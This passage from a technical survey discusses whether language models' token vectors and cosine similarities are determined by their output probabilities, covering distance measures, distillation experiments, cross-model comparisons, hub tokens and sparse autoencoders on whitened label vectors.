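| 18 | fewer than 5 | fewer than 5 | 10 | 12 | 19 |

As the width increased, the surviving models became more alike in both their probabilities and their vectors, and the differences between pairs varied less. This agrees with the earlier result for patch prediction. Nielsen and colleagues think that large networks may inherently tend towards similar solutions. But the counts in the table show that wider networks also learned the task more reliably. The 90% threshold removes the worst failures, but the wider models that passed it may still have been more accurate than the narrow ones, and models that fit the same data better can differ less from one another.

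### The log-likelihood-variance distance

To measure closeness between the models' probabilities in these experiments, Nielsen and colleagues used a new distance that gives improbable labels their full weight. It uses the scaling mentioned earlier, which divides by ψ_p(y), the standard deviation across inputs of label y's log-odds against a pivot label. For each label other than the pivot, the distance compares the two models' scaled log-probabilities:

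$$\operatorname{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi_p(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]$$

It makes the same comparison for the pivot's log-probability, then repeats the procedure with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. The log-likelihood-variance distance is the largest of all these values. (Two further terms compare the standard deviations themselves. They have a weight of only 0.00001 in the experiments, but they ensure that the distance is zero only for models with equal probabilities.)

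Suppose the distance between two models is at most ε. A label's log-odds are its log-probability minus the pivot's, and each of these contributes a difference of at most ε. So the standard deviation of the difference between the models' scaled log-odds is at most 2ε. Combining d labels gives the theorem:

$$\text{dissimilarity} \le 2d\varepsilon$$

Here the dissimilarity is 1 minus a score similar to the mean CCA. The score for the input vectors is computed by taking the log-odds of d labels against the pivot in each model, scaling each to a standard deviation of 1, and averaging the singular values of the covariance matrix between the two models. The same bound holds for the label vectors, with log-probability differences between inputs in place of log-odds. Both dissimilarities depend only on probabilities, so they are the same for all equivalent models. The theorem therefore doesn't limit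 how much the cosines between label vectors can differ.

Lengthening all label vectors by the same factor increases the log-odds and their standard deviations together, so the distance hardly changes. In the constructed pairs, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, and the dissimilarity stayed above 0.999.

The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the distance ε is below 1/(2d). In two dimensions the limit is 0.25, far below the distance of about 1.55 between the two CIFAR-10 models. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model, the limit would be about 0.00065. The bound is also loose. When the researchers added noise to one model's input vectors until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity was still no more than 0.1, although the bound there is 1.

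### The logit distance

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) replace this measure with a simpler one. If u(x) and u′(x) are the centred logits of the two models on an input, the logit distance is the square root of

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2$$

In the earlier example where two models swap the probabilities 0.000999 and 0.000001, the logit distance is 9.8, although the KL divergence is 0.007.

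The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so models close in logit distance are also close in KL divergence. The converse needs an extra assumption. If neither model ever gives a label a probability below some number τ, which must be less than 1/3, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With k labels, τ can be at most 1/k. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, this makes the factor in front of the KL divergence at least 23 million, and it is much larger for real models because they give many tokens probabilities far below 1/k. The paper proves that the dependence on τ can't be much improved. So even a very small KL divergence between two language models guarantees practically nothing about how similar their vectors are.

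The logit distance does give a guarantee. Let μ be the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits, which is their variance in the weakest of the d directions in which they can vary. If μ is positive, then

$$\text{mean CCA} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{d\,\mu}$$

for the input vectors and also for the label vectors. For example, if d = 2, μ = 4 and the logit distance is 1, the mean CCA is at least 0.875. In the four-class example, the squared logit distance is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 at every length. The actual value is 0.5.

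Because the mean CCA can be 1 for both sets of vectors even when the probabilities differ, the paper adds a stricter measure, the linear identifiability dissimilarity. The proof of identifiability used d label differences to calculate the matrix relating two equivalent models' input vectors. The new measure calculates this matrix for every choice of pivot and d other labels, applies it to the second model's input vectors, and takes the root mean square of the remaining error. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are equal, and the logit distance bounds it from above. The bound is weak if the label differences for any choice are nearly linearly dependent.

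The probabilities determine whether this dissimilarity is zero, but not its size. For example, scaling the first model's label vectors and input vectors by inverse factors can double it without changing any probability. Its values are therefore comparable only between models measured against the same reference.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. It is a more direct test than ordinary retraining because the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities rather than only the correct labels. The standard method minimises the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compared it with minimising the absolute or the squared differences between their logits. For each of five teachers, they trained five students with each method.

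The experiments used three datasets: artificial points in 7 classes, photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and generated bird images in 33 classes (SUB). The vectors had 2, 50 and 10 dimensions, respectively, and the teachers' accuracies were 0.999, 0.540 and 0.91.

| Data | What the student minimised | Accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Linear identifiability dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
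| Artificial | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 | 49.5 |
| Artificial | Absolute logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.44 |
| Artificial | Squared logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | 0.492 | 0.767 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit differences | 0.493 | 0.763 | 0.66 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 | 3100 |
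| SUB | Absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| SUB | Squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

Within each dataset, the students have nearly the same accuracy, but those that matched logits have vectors much closer to the teacher's. For the bird images, this difference affected how well a linear classifier could predict an annotated attribute, such as the colour of the crest, from the input vectors. There were 33 possible values, which the teachers had also learned. The classifier's accuracy was 0.92 for the teachers, 0.75 or 0.72 for students that matched logits, and 0.06 for students that minimised the KL divergence, which is only slightly better than guessing.

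This is strong evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to how similar two models' vectors are, but weaker evidence about the KL divergence. On the artificial data and the bird images, the students that matched logits ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Those trained to minimise it had therefore not reached the minimum of their objective, and some of the gap may come from how hard the KL divergence is to minimise.

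Matching logits also makes the student copy the teacher's scores for very unlikely labels, and those scores may be little more than noise. The researchers have not yet tried matching logits on language models, where most tokens are very unlikely in any given context.

Training with cross-entropy may still usually lead to related vectors, even though the guarantees are weak. Other researchers have found linear similarity between models trained this way, and Roeder and colleagues found it among released GPT-2 models. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something other than the loss, such as the early phase of training, may lead different runs to similar solutions.

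## Observations of released language models

Researchers can also measure the vectors of released models, which are far larger than the models in most retraining experiments. However, two released models may differ in size, training data and optimiser, and they never give exactly the same probabilities, so a difference in their geometry has several possible causes.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

Roeder and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2020, using the four released sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and recorded the input vector at every token and the vectors at three earlier layers. They applied SVCCA to every pair of models, keeping the 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions in which the vectors varied most. The smallest model has 768 dimensions, so the last setting keeps all of that model's directions.

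The input vectors were much more strongly correlated between models than the vectors from earlier layers. This fits the identifiability theorem, which covers only the vectors that enter the output layer. Earlier layers can carry information in any form that later layers can decode. However, Roeder and colleagues didn't compare the label vectors, and even with a perfect linear relation, the cosines could still have differed between models.

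### Cosines within a model family

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared cosines directly in three model families: four sizes of GPT-2, five of Llama 3 and three of Gemma 2. Models in the same family share a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. The researchers drew 20,000 tokens at random, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated the results between models.

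Most correlations within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families were high, although the models have different numbers of dimensions. In the three largest Llama 3 models, which are untied (they have separate input and label vectors), the label vectors agreed with those of the rest of the family, but the input vectors did not. The Gemma 2 models agreed poorly with one another, and Lee and colleagues leave this unexplained because too little is known about how those models were trained.

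Models that assign equal probabilities can still have very different cosines, so this agreement is evidence about training. Models in one family probably learn from much the same data in much the same way, and apparently this often leads them to similar solutions. The correlations between base models and their instruction-tuned versions were close to 1, but they are less informative because instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights.

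A high correlation doesn't mean that the cosines are similar. Suppose all the label vectors in one model have length 1, and a second model adds the same unit vector, orthogonal to all of them, to each one. Every cosine c then becomes (c + 1)/2, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.8. The correlation between the two models' cosines is exactly 1, yet if tokens count as similar when their cosine is above 0.75, a pair with cosine 0.6 in the first model is similar only in the second. Token frequency might also account for part of the correlation. If rare tokens stay close to the mean label vector in both models, they will have high cosines with one another in both, regardless of their meaning.

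#### Neighbourhoods

Lee and colleagues also approximated each token's vector by a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights adding up to 1. For most tokens, the weights were very similar across the models in a family. If the sums were exact, the same weights would work in every equivalent model under the diversity condition. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, ten neighbours generally give only an approximation, so the best weights, like the choice of neighbours, depend on distances, which a paired linear change can alter. The probabilities therefore don't determine this agreement either.

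Another measure in the same paper is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, this number is 508 for "56", whose neighbours are other numbers, and 577 for "police". It is 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours have little in common, and about 605 for random vectors. The results correlated well between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but poorly between Gemma 2 models.

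#### Transferring steering vectors

Lee and colleagues also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden vectors to make some behaviour more likely. They used the label vectors of 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's label vectors to another's, then applied the map to steering vectors. Steering vectors mapped from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters changed how the 8-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions about, for example, sycophancy and refusal. In most cases, the effect followed the same trend as that of the larger model's own steering vectors.

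In theory, this is the wrong map for steering vectors, which near the output layer should transform like input vectors, by the inverse transpose of the map that relates the label vectors. The two maps agree up to a scale factor only if they are rotations or reflections combined with uniform scaling. The success of the transfer therefore suggests that the label vectors in these families are related by something not too far from a rotation, which equal probabilities would not guarantee. This evidence is indirect, because a steering vector can have roughly the right effect without pointing in exactly the right direction.

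### Agreement across families

Models from different families usually have different tokenisers, which makes their token vectors harder to compare. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared models from three multilingual families on about 45,000 tokens that the families have in common, counting how many of a token's 100 nearest neighbours by cosine two models share. Two large XLM-R models shared 60 on average. The mT5 models typically shared 20 to 30 with others, and a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters shared only 5 to 10. Two random sets of 100 tokens would share about 0.2, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. However, these are input vectors, which are also label vectors only in tied models.

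Picozzi compared models by their predictions, which avoided the need for a common tokeniser. His ten models came from seven training pipelines, used four tokenisers and had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Some were recurrent or state-space networks instead of transformers. Rankings of text pairs by the distance between predictions agreed better across models than rankings by the distance between last-layer vectors. The average rank correlation was 0.62 for vectors from a middle layer and 0.61 for those from the last layer.

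By this measure, the last layers of different models agreed no better than their middle layers, unlike in the GPT-2 comparison. The two findings are compatible if linear maps other than rotations relate the last layers of different models. SVCCA largely allows for such maps, but a comparison of distances does not. This is only one possible explanation, because the models and texts also differed between the two studies.

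Picozzi checked the agreement between models' predictions by converting each prediction into probabilities for the first byte of the text that follows, so that all the models had the same list of outcomes. Agreement between models with different tokenisers was then 0.91. He also removed whatever similar spelling or the best predictor based on short word sequences could explain, and at least 98% of the original agreement remained.

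He also stretched the hidden vectors unevenly at random while keeping every prediction the same. Agreement between hidden vectors fell steadily, which is consistent with Cain's results on image classifiers. Agreement between predictions stayed constant to machine precision, as it had to, because the predictions hadn't changed.

These models can agree highly without being nearly equivalent. For pairs of models with the same tokeniser, Picozzi measured the distance between the two models' predictions on the same text, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. The median was between 0.30 and 0.71, depending on the model pair, although the models' rankings of text pairs had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83.

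### Shared and separate token vectors

*Representational Capacity* measured the cosines between token vectors in dozens of open models and found two groups. In the first, the average cosine between two tokens is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of these models are tied. In the second, the cosines cluster tightly around zero. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.0645, while random directions in its 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.031. A few tied models belong to the second group and some untied ones to the first, so tying doesn't fully explain the division.

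The measurements use the vectors of the tokens a model reads, so comparing the groups largely means comparing vectors that the softmax uses with vectors that it doesn't. The measurements don't show what the label vectors of untied models look like.

An average cosine well above zero means the vectors share a common direction. If each vector is rescaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is the squared length of the mean vector, apart from a tiny correction for pairing each token with itself. An average of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a mean of length 0.71. As discussed earlier, Adam tends to move the mean label vector away from zero. In a tied model, this also moves the input vectors, because the input and output share one matrix. This could explain why most models in the first group are tied. If so, the output matrices of untied models should also have a common direction, which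 could be tested by measuring them.

*Representational Capacity* infers that token vectors with a high average cosine can't serve as distinguishable, nearly orthogonal directions. This doesn't follow for label vectors, because any component they all share cancels in the log-odds, and what remains may well be nearly orthogonal. Checking this requires centring the vectors before measuring the cosines.

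The average also affects how to interpret a single cosine. A cosine of 0.95 between two tokens is unremarkable in a model whose average cosine is 0.9, but would be exceptional in a model whose cosines cluster around zero.

#### Frequency

Cosines can also depend on how common a word is. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took pairs of sentences containing the same word and computed the cosine between its hidden vectors in BERT, an older language model. For the most frequent words, human judges considered the word to have the same meaning in 54% of the pairs, but a cutoff on the cosine classified only 25% that way. On a second dataset, adding frequency to a linear model that predicted human similarity ratings from the cosine raised the variance explained from 44.3% to only 44.6%.

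These vectors represent words in context, so the result doesn't apply directly to label vectors. In a language model's output layer, the effect of frequency may depend on the optimiser, since the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector had opposite signs under Adam and Coupled Adam.

### Hubs

Lists of nearest neighbours can also mislead if the same few tokens, called hubs, appear on most of them. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs among the label vectors of five language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They counted a token as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 tokens, ten times the average. They used both Euclidean distance and the distance between vectors rescaled to length 1, which ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity.

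| Model | Hubs by distance | Most lists for one token | Hubs by cosine | Most lists for one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama 3 | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |

In OPT, which has about 50,000 tokens, one token is among the ten nearest neighbours of nearly every other token by Euclidean distance. Most of the top hubs, the tokens that appear on the most nearest-neighbour lists, are junk, such as long runs of spaces, placeholder entries, or odd combinations of punctuation and line breaks. How often a hub appears on these lists doesn't correlate with how often it occurs in text.

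High dimension is a common cause of hubs. Distances between random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly equal, so a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes a near neighbour of many others. The distances in Pythia and OPT have the expected gap above zero, but those in OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3 do not. The researchers do not settle what causes the hubs in these last three models. Training may have left the vectors of tokens that almost never occur very close together, which would fit both the tiny distances and the junk tokens.

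When the researchers instead compare texts with tokens, treating the most probable next tokens as a text's nearest neighbours, they still find many hubs, but these are commas, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". The number of times a hub appears as a neighbour correlates with its frequency in the same kind of text (0.63 or higher in every model). Hubs are also often the correct next token. On one collection of texts, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise.

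These prediction hubs depend only on probabilities, so all equivalent models have the same ones. Hubs among label vectors can differ between equivalent models, because a shift can change which tokens are hubs by cosine, and a paired linear change can alter the hubs by either measure.

Nielsen and colleagues also counted hubs at several points in Pythia's training:

| Training step | Prediction hubs | Hubs by distance | Hubs by cosine |
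|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 494 | 849 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 541 | 126 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 530 | 144 | 0 |
| 64,000 | 544 | 220 | 8 |
| 143,000 (end) | 540 | 219 | 213 |

Nearly all the hubs by cosine appeared in the second half of training, while the number of prediction hubs hardly changed. The predictions kept changing, so the earlier and later models aren't equivalent. But someone who listed nearest neighbours by cosine at step 64,000 and again at the end of training could see a large difference that has little to do with how the model's behaviour changed.

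The researchers recommend applying a standard correction for hubs before using such distances. The correction may remove the junk tokens from the lists, but the remaining neighbours would still depend on the choice of coordinates.

### A sparse autoencoder on whitened label vectors

Whitening removes that dependence under the diversity condition, but it doesn't necessarily make the results more meaningful. In an experiment relevant to this question, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the label vectors of Gemma-2-2B (*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. Researchers then judge whether the tokens that use a feature most have something in common.

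The researchers removed rare and meaningless tokens, which left 186,032, and whitened the remaining vectors. Their autoencoder had 2,048 main features, each with 32 more specific ones, and used five main features per token. For "Chicago", the main features included ones for large cities, "American" and its variants, and US states. The specific feature under US states picked out Midwestern states such as Iowa and Kansas. When they trained the autoencoder on the unwhitened vectors, the features were completely different and they could see no coherent meaning in them.

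The theory suggests that the choice of coordinates can affect which features a sparse autoencoder learns. The autoencoder minimises the squared distance between each vector and its reconstruction, so directions in which the vectors vary a lot dominate the result. A paired linear change can alter which directions those are, so autoencoders trained on the original vectors of two equivalent models could learn different features. After whitening, the two sets of vectors would differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their best reconstructions would correspond.

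The experiment is suggestive but limited evidence that whitening reveals meaning. It used one model, and the researchers judged the features by eye, without a score, from examples chosen to show a variety of feature types. Two of them, Park and Veitch, had proposed the causal inner product that motivates the whitening. Whitening also changes the overall scale of the vectors, so the same penalties and learning rate may have suited the whitened data better. A fairer test would tune these settings for each version, add a version with centred but unwhitened vectors, and have people rate the features without knowing which version produced them.

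No one has yet tested whether whitening also makes the cosines of different models agree. The Gemma 2 family would be a good test case because its models' raw cosines differed so much in the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

### Recovering output layers from outputs

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reported in 2024 that the outputs of deployed commercial models had revealed their hidden dimension and, up to a linear transformation, their output layer. This agrees with the identifiability theorems, since the probabilities determine both under the diversity condition, apart from a shift.

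The theory also implies that cosines computed from a recovered output layer need not match those in the original weights. Even someone with unlimited access to a model's outputs could not work out the cosine between two tokens' label vectors unless they also knew enough about the architecture or training to rule out other values.

### Cosine and meaning in a single model

Within one model, tokens with high cosines are often related. The tokens with the highest cosines in *Representational Capacity* include groups such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and the cosines in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's larger models correlated with human similarity ratings. These findings are compatible with the proof that cosine is not identifiable, because the proof concerns all the models that give the same probabilities, and each cosine was measured in the one model that training happened to produce.

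For example, suppose a model has the label vectors (3,1) for "cat", (3,-1) for "dog", (-3,1) for "car" and (-3,-1) for "lorry", and four equally common inputs with the vectors (1,0), (-1,0), (0,1) and (0,-1). A second model divides the first coordinate of every label vector by 3 and multiplies the second by 3. It also multiplies the first coordinate of every input vector by 3 and divides the second by 3. Both models give the same probabilities.

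| Pair | Cosine in the first model | Cosine in the second model | Variance of log-odds in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.8 | -0.8 | 2 |
| cat and car | -0.8 | 0.8 | 18 |
| cat and lorry | -1 | -1 | 20 |

In the first model, the cosines match the words' meanings, since the two animals are close and so are the two vehicles. In the second, "cat" is close to "car" and almost opposite to "dog". The variances show that both models have learned the same thing about when each word is likely, but only the first model's cosines match it.

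Training can favour models like the first. If it penalised the squared lengths of the label vectors and input vectors equally, the solution with the lowest penalty would have a cosine of 0.5 between "cat" and "dog" and -0.5 between "cat" and "car". The cosines would then reflect meaning because of the data and the penalty together. So if a model's cosines correlate with human judgements, that is a good reason to use them to find related tokens in that model. The correlation would have to be measured again in another model, even one with identical probabilities.
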